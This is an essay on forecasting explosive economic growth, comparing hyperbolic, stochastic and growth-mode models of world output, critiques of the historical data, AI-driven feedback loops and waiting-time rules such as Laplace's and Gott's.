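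| Year | Curve of von Foerster and colleagues (billions) | Constant growth at the 1950s rate (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9.2 | 7.8 |

For a long time the curve looked impressive. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported there in 1987 that population was "still ahead of schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that the curve was closer to the truth in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still ahead in 1994. Population and the curve were so close in those years that which was ahead depends on whose population figures one uses.

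The curve did well because population at first grew faster than it predicted. The curve's growth rate in any year is about one divided by the number of years left until it reaches infinity, so it averaged only 1.6% in the 1960s, when actual population grew by 2% a year. By the mid-1970s, population was about 13% above the curve. But actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, whereas the curve's growth rate kept rising, to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The curve took about twenty years to catch up, and during that time population stayed above it even though growth was no longer accelerating.

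Population growth slowed because women went from having about five children each on average in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. In Kremer's model, better technology increases the population because families at subsistence level raise more children when they have more food. But in the twentieth century, families that became richer mostly chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had allowed that lower birth rates might avert the problem, but their curve gave no way to predict when.

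The data also never determined the end date precisely. *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the curve, notes that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Two thousand years of data can seem to fit quite different end dates because most of the data come from long before any of them.

### Roodman's stochastic model

Roodman moved from population to gross world product (GWP), partly because he thinks output is a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. He also wanted to allow for chance. Earlier authors had fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between it and the data as errors, but wars and plagues have lasting effects. If an epidemic halves the population, fewer people are left to invent things, which delays every later invention.

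He therefore used a stochastic differential equation, which describes change that is partly random. The mathematician Kiyosi Itô did more than anyone else to develop the calculus behind such equations, in the mid-twentieth century, and economists later used it to price stock options. Roodman's equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term in the brackets is the hyperbolic equation. The second adds steady losses, such as knowledge that people forget, at a rate δ. In the last term, dW is a random step up or down at each moment, and σ sets how large these steps usually are. Growth depends on Y, so a shock to Y also affects later growth. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been.

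Roodman's preferred data begin in 10,000 BCE, when he puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Much of the early series is a population series, since he had only a few estimates of income before 1500 and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The population figures are also rough, and the database he used for their uncertainty gives a margin of 100% for 10,000 BCE and 25% for 1700. Errors that push all the observations in the same direction don't seem to matter much. When Roodman lowered every observation in line with its margin, the median explosion date moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he raised them all it moved to 2043.

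He then found the constants that made each observation most probable, given the one before it. The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When he simulated thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. The timing of the simulated explosions varied widely. In a sample of twenty histories, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

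Simulations that start from GWP in 2019 vary much less. Their median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of ±16 years, and the probability of never exploding is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite GWP possible without making it inevitable, but it remained almost certain.

Nobody should adopt 1 in 10^69 as a probability, because it assumes that the equation is right. A forecaster who thinks there is a 1% chance that the equation no longer applies has a reason for doubt that is 10^67 times larger. Even the median date depends on which data go in:

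| Data | Estimate of B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

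Roodman only mildly prefers the first row. He leaves out most of the yearly data because output may swing around a trend in the short run, which would bias B downwards. He also leaves out data from before 10,000 BCE because language may have changed how ideas spread. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice about yearly data alone moves the date by 26 years. The population row resembles the 1960 exercise with sixty more years of data, and its end date is about 150 years later than von Foerster's.

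When fitted to the version of the million-year data with yearly observations, Roodman's model implies that a human economy starting in 1 million BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off, which would make civilisation a fluke. Roodman suggests that this might be true, since only histories in which the economy took off contain anyone to study them. He also suggests that the model is substantially incomplete, which seems the likelier explanation.

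### Where the model fits badly

A good fit to the whole of history is a weak test, because the same data determined the model's constants. Roodman therefore also backtested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date, simulating what should come next, and checking where the actual figure fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the percentiles of the actual figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order.

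A formal test on the preferred version of the model rejects the hypothesis that its successive errors are independent (p = 0.007). Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's prediction from data up to 1700. That alone is only mildly surprising, since a result at least this extreme in either direction would happen about one time in ten. But the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each of those predictions took the earlier growth into account. The four figures since 1990 are all at low percentiles.

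In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding reads these percentiles as a strong sign that the model doesn't describe the path we are on. Nearly all the percentiles from 1600 to 1970 are high, while those from 1980 to 2019 are all low and have generally kept falling. He seems right that this is serious, because each prediction starts from the actual GWP at the previous observation, so earlier errors don't carry over. The low percentiles are therefore separate misses in the same direction, although there are only a few of them.

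The recent misses have a simple cause. The model works out growth from the level of GWP and takes no direct account of how fast GWP has been growing lately. With Roodman's constants and the GWP of 2019, in billions of dollars, the main term gives

g = 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 7%

and the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was indeed about 7%. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. This is also why Roodman's explosion is less than thirty years away, while the worked example with nearly the same B, starting from 3%, gave 61.

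Davidson, who studied the model for his own report on explosive growth, shows how much its starting growth rate of 7% matters. The most advanced economies have recently grown by about 2% a year. Going from 2% to 7% multiplies the growth rate by about as much as going from 7% to 24%, so in this sense the model starts halfway to explosive growth. The half it skips is also the slower one. With B = 0.55, growth takes about 45 years to rise from 2% to 4%, but only 13 years to rise from 7% to 14%.

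In the original model, the median date for growth of 30% a year is 2043. When Davidson forced the model to start from 3.5%, roughly the recent world average, the date moved to about 2075. When he started it from 2%, the date moved to 2110 or later. He doesn't claim that these versions are better, since the past few decades may have been unusually slow, but he would give them more weight than the original as an outside view. That seems reasonable for a forecast about the next thirty years, because the original model is wrong about this year's growth by a factor of two, which makes its date for 30% growth hard to trust.

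The projected end date has also moved later as data have been added. Roodman reports that the same method gives a median explosion date of 2031 when applied to his data up to 2000. Adding nineteen more years of data made the date sixteen years later, 2047. If the economist Brad De Long's series for early incomes is used instead, the data up to 2000 give 2022, which has already passed.

Together, the misses suggest that growth jumped in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and then levelled off, which a smooth curve can't reproduce. Robin Hanson describes history as a series of separate growth modes, which allows for such jumps. Ben Garfinkel questions whether the ancient data show a smooth acceleration at all.

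### Whether more output still means more people

Davidson attributes the levelling off to a change in how output affects population. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Since about 1880, fertility has fallen in richer countries even as output per person has risen, so extra output no longer produces extra people. He argues that Roodman's model relies on this link between output and population, although it has only one variable and does not explicitly include population.

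Without the link, Davidson prefers semi-endogenous growth models, in which research improves technology but each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last. Technology then grows steadily only while the number of researchers grows steadily, as it roughly has for the past century. These models can reproduce the acceleration before 1900, when output still limited population, and the steady growth since. They also explain why growth in the leading economies hasn't risen since 1900, although the world now has about five times as many people. Under these models, economic growth will gradually slow if population stops growing, as demographers expect it to.

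A broken link doesn't rule out explosive growth in principle, since investment could still feed back into technology and capital. Whether growth explodes depends on how quickly research gets harder, which is represented by a number φ in Roodman's more detailed model with several inputs. If φ is −3, a doubling of technology cuts the progress from a given research budget to one eighth. With population inside the loop, he finds that the economy is unstable for any φ above −9, and data for the United States since 1930 suggest a φ of about −3. By this measure, the economy is well inside the explosive range even though ideas are getting harder to find.

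But if population no longer responds to output and the other constants stay the same, the threshold in Roodman's formula rises from −9 to about −1.6, and an economy with a φ of −3 no longer explodes. Davidson's objection is therefore strong enough to reverse Roodman's result using his own equations, though the constants are only illustrative and the estimate of φ is rough.

AI systems could restore the link if they could do the work of human researchers, because more output would then pay for more of them, and they would produce more ideas. Davidson thinks the hyperbolic model would then become relevant again, though the details could be very different. But the model cannot predict when this will happen, because it assumes that the loop is already working. It is therefore circular to argue, as some people have, that AI must arrive by the 2040s because the model predicts 30% growth by then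 and only AI could cause such growth. That date was calculated as if the loop had never stopped.

### The model as one outside view

Roodman presents his model as an outside view to set against a common inside view, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. He doesn't believe that GWP will become infinite in 2047, as the model projects. He wants forecasters to notice the disagreement between the two views and learn from it, but he doesn't ask them to favor the outside view.

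Roodman's main argument is that the theory behind steady growth is weaker than it looks. In the standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, the economy settles into constant growth because the model assumes, without explaining why, that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. Roodman finds that if investment can increase every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays.

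He also doubts that population growth can account for the steady growth of the past two centuries. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Defenders of the semi-endogenous models can reply that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. But the share of people who work in research can't rise forever, so this reply suggests that growth will slow.

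This argument counts against treating 2% or 3% growth as the natural state of an economy, but it helps much less in choosing between an explosion and a slowdown. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and concludes that the present one might be permanent or might be a pause of a century or so. A forecaster who accepts this has reason to consider explosive growth possible, but not to expect it around 2047.

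The instability can also lead to collapse. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production used up but that slowly renewed itself. Output took off about a thousand years earlier than it had without the renewal, because the economy had more to work with. As growth approached the explosion, resources ran down faster than they could recover, and output fell to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably change their behaviour as resources ran out, and his model doesn't allow for that.

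## Other readings of the same economic history

The past ten thousand years of economic growth can look like a smooth acceleration or like long periods of steady growth separated by a few jumps. The past 150 years in the richest countries look like steady growth, and slowing population growth suggests that output growth will slow too. A forecaster's prior for the next thirty years depends on which of these patterns she extends.

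### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats world output as the sum of several economies that grow side by side, each at its own constant rate:

Y(t) = a₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + a₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

D is each part's doubling time and a is its starting size. A part that doubles quickly can be too small to notice for thousands of years, but it eventually outgrows the rest, and the whole economy then grows at its rate. Hanson's term for a period dominated by one part is "growth mode". He fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. The figures below are for two versions of the model in his May 2000 draft.

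| | Sum of four exponentials | Blend of three exponentials (preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed mode | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Year when industry became the largest part | 1903 | 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time of the next mode | About 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

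The part that doubles every 58 years has no natural interpretation. It seems to be there because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore replaced the plus sign with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which combines an old part x with a new part y and is an ordinary sum when a is 1. If a is large, the larger part determines nearly all of the result and the transition is sudden, while if a is near zero, the transition is very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

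He predicts the next mode by assuming that it will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. In the preferred version, the doubling time fell by a factor of 246 from hunting to farming and 144 from farming to industry. He adds a third case, the change from animal brain growth to human hunting. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, which gives a factor of about 150. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

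This is less precise than it looks, because the plain sum fits the data nearly as well and gives anything from three weeks to four years. The dates are even less certain. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as an earlier economic mode did, the preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson wrote. Using brains as the model gives 2072, and counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the abstract of the final paper, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

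Hanson also ran a backtest on data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output rose 37-fold. The plain sum's result is impressive, but industrial growth had begun well before 1900, so the test shows that the model can extend an existing mode, not that it can predict a new one. Since 2000, growth has fallen short of both versions. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and the preferred version implies growth of 5% to 6% in 2020. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%.

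Two transitions also make a poor base rate, because the result changes by a factor of about 3,000 depending on the unit of time. Two in two million years give a probability of about 0.003% for the next thirty years. But by Hanson's count, output has doubled about 26 times over the same period, which gives roughly 8% per doubling, or 10% for the next thirty years if output grows by 3% a year. Hanson suggests that a larger economy produces more attempts at finding a new mode, which favours counting doublings, but two cases are too few to settle the choice.

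Roodman points out that a series of ever faster growth modes would also end in a singularity, as the hyperbolic model does. If each mode lasted nine doublings, a mode in which the economy doubled every two weeks would be over in about four months, and in the next the economy would double every two or three hours. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence long before that.

### Whether growth accelerated before industry

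Everyone in this debate agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asks whether growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, as Kremer's model implies. If it had, industrialisation continued an old trend that might resume; otherwise, it may have been a one-off change. Garfinkel found very little support for the old trend and thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

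Garfinkel mainly objects to the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six population datasets and describes the approach behind all of them as educated guesswork. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets and found that the best-grounded ones are at least weakly in tension with a hyperbolic trend.

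The results depend on the estimation method too. When Garfinkel used more recent data to estimate a key parameter of Kremer's model, the model no longer clearly predicted hyperbolic growth. In the discussion of his post, he reported that fitting the equation to population figures up to 1700 put B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, but its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so the figures before 1700 can't rule out either view.

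Roodman replied that much of the critique tests the wrong claim. Under Garfinkel's hypothesis, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), but growth explodes for any B above zero. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman is right that the curve still reaches infinity, but the date varies widely. With growth of 3% today, the explosion is 33 years away if B is 1 and 333 years away if B is 0.1, so a forecast for the next thirty years depends on the size of B as well as its sign.

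The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be useless, because a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration around that date. But he objects that discarding them mostly returns him to his prior, which favours smooth acceleration because a model with a series of jumps needs more parameters.

Extra parameters put a model at a disadvantage because they spread its probability over more possible histories. Suppose a model has a parameter with twenty equally likely values, only one of which fits the data. Its average fit over all twenty is then about a twentieth of its best fit. To do as well as a model without the parameter, its best fit has to make the data twenty times as probable as that model does. With two such parameters, the factor is four hundred.

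Hanson's models each have eight free parameters, while a simple hyperbolic curve has three. The best hyperbolic curve he found reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his models. That improvement would easily justify five more parameters if the 54 data points were independent, but Hanson's errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. He also relies on the same early population figures as Kremer, and he didn't compare his models with one like Roodman's, which allows for random shocks.

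Garfinkel thinks the extra parameters have some independent support. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed, so it would be unsurprising if industrial societies followed a different growth process. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely unless they all changed together, because growth would have accelerated gradually if they changed at different times. Garfinkel believes they did change within the same few centuries, although he admits that economic historians have no satisfying account of why.

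The data are so poor that the critique seems to undermine any forecast that relies on a precise value of B. It does less to undermine the idea that growth might accelerate again. Garfinkel says that even someone convinced that growth changes in jumps should assign a probability above 50% to at least one more jump, given that there have been two. He sets no deadline for that jump, so the estimate could be right even if a jump is unlikely in the next thirty years. Karnofsky's best guess, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, is that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

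### Steady growth and slowdown

Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, contrasts this with the longer record of gross world product, whose annual growth first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson would give the shorter record more weight in near-term forecasts, because its data are newer and better, and the longer record more weight in long-term ones.

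Davidson explains the steady growth with semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find. In the version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth rate of technology is

g = L^λ · A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth stays steady only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times g. If λ is 1 and β is 3, for example, technology growth of 1% a year takes 3% more researchers every year.

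If the number of researchers stops growing, L^λ becomes a constant and we're left with the hyperbolic equation, except that B is now −β. The same equation therefore covers acceleration, steady growth and slowdown, depending on the sign of B. In each case, the growth rate after t years follows from

1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − B·t

| Value of B | Reading | Growth in 30 years, starting from 2% | Growth in 75 years |
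|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Roodman's estimate | 3.0% | 11% |
| 0 | Steady growth | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| −1 | Equal yearly additions | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| −3 | β of 3 and no growth in researchers | 0.7% | 0.4% |

These numbers show only the shape of each path, because the readings concern different quantities, such as GWP and productivity. Over thirty years the paths differ by a couple of percentage points, little more than the ordinary variation in growth between decades. A forecaster could therefore wait a long time before she could tell from new data which path the economy was on.

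The third row describes the finding in *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grows by a constant amount. Its percentage growth rate therefore falls, whereas economists normally assume that the rate is constant. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that Bayesian estimation favours constant additions even when the prior makes them improbable. This reading also needs transitions, because in the distant past the size of the additions changed from one period to the next.

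Slowing population growth also suggests that economic growth could slow. Roodman notes that even the high variant of the United Nations projection shows population growth falling from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible for this reason.

### What economists forecast

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) surveyed experts about the average growth of output per person up to 2100, and compared their answers with forecasts from a statistical method that extrapolates slow movements in past growth. The experts' mean estimate was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If that uncertainty is normally distributed, the central 90% runs from 0.3% to 3.9%. Over ninety years, growth at the low end would multiply output per person by 1.3, and growth at the high end would multiply it by about 31.

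Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) used a statistical model instead of a survey, fitting it to output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They then used what the countries have in common to simulate the next hundred years. Combining the countries narrows the forecast ranges, but they remain very wide.

Neither forecast is independent evidence against a transition. The second uses data that begin after industrial growth was well under way. Davidson points out that the experts in the survey saw growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration or what AI might do. Nobody asked them directly about explosive growth, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

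All of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. Davidson says their answers fit normal distributions, which would put the probability of explosive growth far below 1%. But average growth over ninety years can be low even if growth explodes near the end. Eighty years of growth at 2% followed by ten years at 30% average only 4.8%, so an expert who expected that could still have given an answer below 5%. The survey is better evidence about growth in the next few decades than about whether an explosion will come by 2100.

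### If AI can replace labour

Davidson argues that the choice between these models depends on whether AI can replace human workers. Besides restoring the old feedback between output and ideas, such AI would change how investment works. In standard models, extra machines add less and less if the number of workers stays the same. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines doubles output, and capital grows each year by

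s·A − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. If s is 25%, A is 0.4 and δ is 5%, growth is 5% a year. Better technology that doubles A raises growth to 15%, and another doubling raises it to 35%. Each improvement now raises the growth rate itself, whereas in the standard model it eventually raises only the level of output.

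Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reach a similar view after considering nine counterarguments. They think that AI that can broadly substitute for human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times faster, as the industrial revolution did. But they consider high confidence unwarranted because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI, how quickly automation will proceed, or whether land and energy will run short.

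Philosophical critics of an intelligence explosion consider its growth assumptions too ambitious. Ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and a single slow step, which economists call a weak link, can hold up all the others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti show automation leads to explosive growth only if all the weak links disappear. If AI does 99% of a job instantly but people still need the usual time for the remaining 1%, the job gets only a hundred times faster. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

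A weak link is a better argument against infinite growth than against explosive growth. If a weak link capped output at a hundred times its present level, the economy could still grow by 30% a year for 17 years before reaching the cap.

Demand could limit growth more tightly. When one product becomes much cheaper, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on services such as restaurant meals and massages, which are harder to automate. The economy's growth rate then moves towards that of its slowest-growing products. People might also respond to higher productivity by working less. An economist who reviewed Davidson's report gave explosive growth in productivity about a 20% chance if AI could do every human task, but gave explosive growth in output a roughly zero chance. The second estimate may be too confident, since billions of people are still poor enough to want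 much more of almost everything.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

If Davidson is right, evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should count for more than another curve fitted to ancient population figures. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, or, in the notation above, whether B is above zero for AI algorithms.

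Their calculation follows one trip around the loop. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort, which in turn produces more efficient algorithms. Progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (research effort added per unit of capability) × (capability added by better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the last term 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

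Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model that Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers little or no help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

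The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. With the same growth in research effort, that estimate raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation shows what to measure, but it can't yet support much confidence that the feedback is too weak.

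The gain per point is also probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But they also note that shortages of computing power or data could weaken the loop, and that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

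Fast progress isn't good evidence that the feedback has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that productive research can make AI improve rapidly without any self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Self-amplification can also end when research becomes harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI has to improve in two ways for acceleration to last. It has to become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace, and it has to become cheaper to run, or the number of automated researchers will stop growing.

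Even a loop that accelerates AI research might have little effect on GWP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code that a computer can check, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could get better at improving algorithms at an ever faster rate while the economy continued to grow at 2% or 3% a year.

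## Estimating from how long people have waited

The growth models discussed so far need data on output, population or research, and forecasters disagree about which data to trust. A simpler approach starts from how long people have waited for something that hasn't happened. Industrial growth has lasted about 200 years without another transition, and researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956. Several rules turn a wait like this into a probability without a theory of what causes the event. They still require an assumption about how probable the event was before the wait began, and their results differ mostly because they make different assumptions.

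### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 to be equally likely. After S successes in n trials, this gives

chance of success in the next trial = (S + 1) / (n + 2)

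It is as if she had seen one extra success and one extra failure before she started counting. The extra success keeps the probability above zero for an event that has never happened. After n failures and no successes, the chance is 1/(n + 2), which is the form that Ord used for pivotal events. It falls with every further failure, so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (n + m + 1)

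Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied this to AGI. A conference at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The chance of success in the next year was therefore 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%.

To use the rule, a forecaster has to divide time into trials, and the answer can depend on how she does it. Suppose that she has waited one year for an event and wants to know how likely it is in the coming year:

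| Length of a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the coming year | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| A month | 12 | 12 | 48% |
| A day | 365 | 365 | 49.9% |

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, explain that people who count time in different units begin with different priors. Someone who counts in years gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. Someone who counts in days gives it a 50% chance on the first day, and therefore a 99.7% chance in the first year. Because their priors differ so much, they still disagree a year later.

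The unit of time matters less after a long wait. Counting in days gives the same 20% chance of AGI by 2036 as counting in years. But the prior behind that 20% is hard to defend, because it implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects more generally that the rule treats a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed.

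### A version that doesn't depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a constant but unknown hazard rate, λ. If a forecaster knows nothing at all about λ, switching from years to days shouldn't change her prior. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ has this property. It gives a rate between 0.1% and 1% a year the same weight as one between 1% and 10%. If the event has happened S times in T years, the chance that it doesn't happen in the next t years is then

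(1 + t/T)^(−S)

This breaks down when S is zero, because the formula then gives a 100% chance that the event never happens. The prior puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and no wait is long enough to rule those rates out. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one extra success, as Laplace did, which gives

chance of the event within t years = t / (T + t)

Laplace's rule gives the same formula if the trials become shorter and shorter. After a one-year wait, the chance for the coming year is 50%, whatever unit of time is used. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the extra success makes the formula aggressive. It works badly when the wait has been short but there is good reason to expect a long one, and when the forecast covers a much longer period than the wait.

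The rule can also use earlier occurrences. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or above between mid-2022 and 2030. They got 52% from the date of the latest such earthquake, 62% from the latest three and 56% from the latest fourteen. The estimates are similar because large earthquakes in Chile have come at a fairly steady rate.

Transitions in economic growth behave very differently. If we start the clock when farming began, about 10,000 years ago, there have been two transitions, and the formula that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for a period that begins with an occurrence gives

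1 − (1 + 100/10,000)^(−2) ≈ 2%

for another one in the next century. If we start the clock at industrialisation and count only the wait since then, we get 100/300, or 33%. Both calculations assume a constant hazard. A forecaster who thinks transitions have become more frequent will prefer the second, but then her reason for preferring it is a view about acceleration, which the wait can't supply.

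### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in another way. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. There was therefore a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If he had, the Wall would stand for another third of its age to three times its age, or between 2 years 8 months and 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

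Gott (1993) published the general argument in *Nature*. Let T be the age of something and L the total time it will last. If someone observes it at a random moment of its existence, T/L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The thing ends within t more years if L is less than T + t, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of this is

1 − T/(T + t) = t / (T + t)

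Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) gives a more general form, in which the remaining time is between a and b times the time already elapsed with probability 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Gott usually sets a at 1/39 and b at 39, which makes the probability 95%.

If a growth regime has lasted 200 years, the chance that it ends in the next century is 100/300, or one in three, and the chance that it ends in the next thirty years is 30/230, or 13%. The 95% range for its remaining life is 5 to 7,800 years. The upper end is just short of the physical limit on how long growth of 2% a year could continue.

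The answer depends on when the regime began, and people can reasonably date it in several ways:

| What counts as the present regime | Age | Chance that it ends within 30 years | Chance that it ends within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth of the world economy since 1950 | 75 years | 29% | 57% |
| Steady growth of output per person in the leading economies | 150 years | 17% | 40% |
| Industrial growth | 200 years | 13% | 33% |

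Karnofsky began with a chart that starts in 1950 because it makes steady growth look normal. Under Gott's rule, the same chart gives the highest probability of change, because something that began recently hasn't yet shown that it can last. But a chart's start date doesn't show when the trend began, so anyone who uses the first row needs a reason to think that a new regime began around 1950.

The one in three for industrial growth covers faster growth, slower growth and collapse together.

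### Whether the present is a random moment

Gott's rule depends entirely on the assumption that the observation comes at a random moment. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that this assumption no longer helps once the observer knows the thing's age. In one of his examples, Gott's rule gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150, because it ignores what people know about human lifespans.

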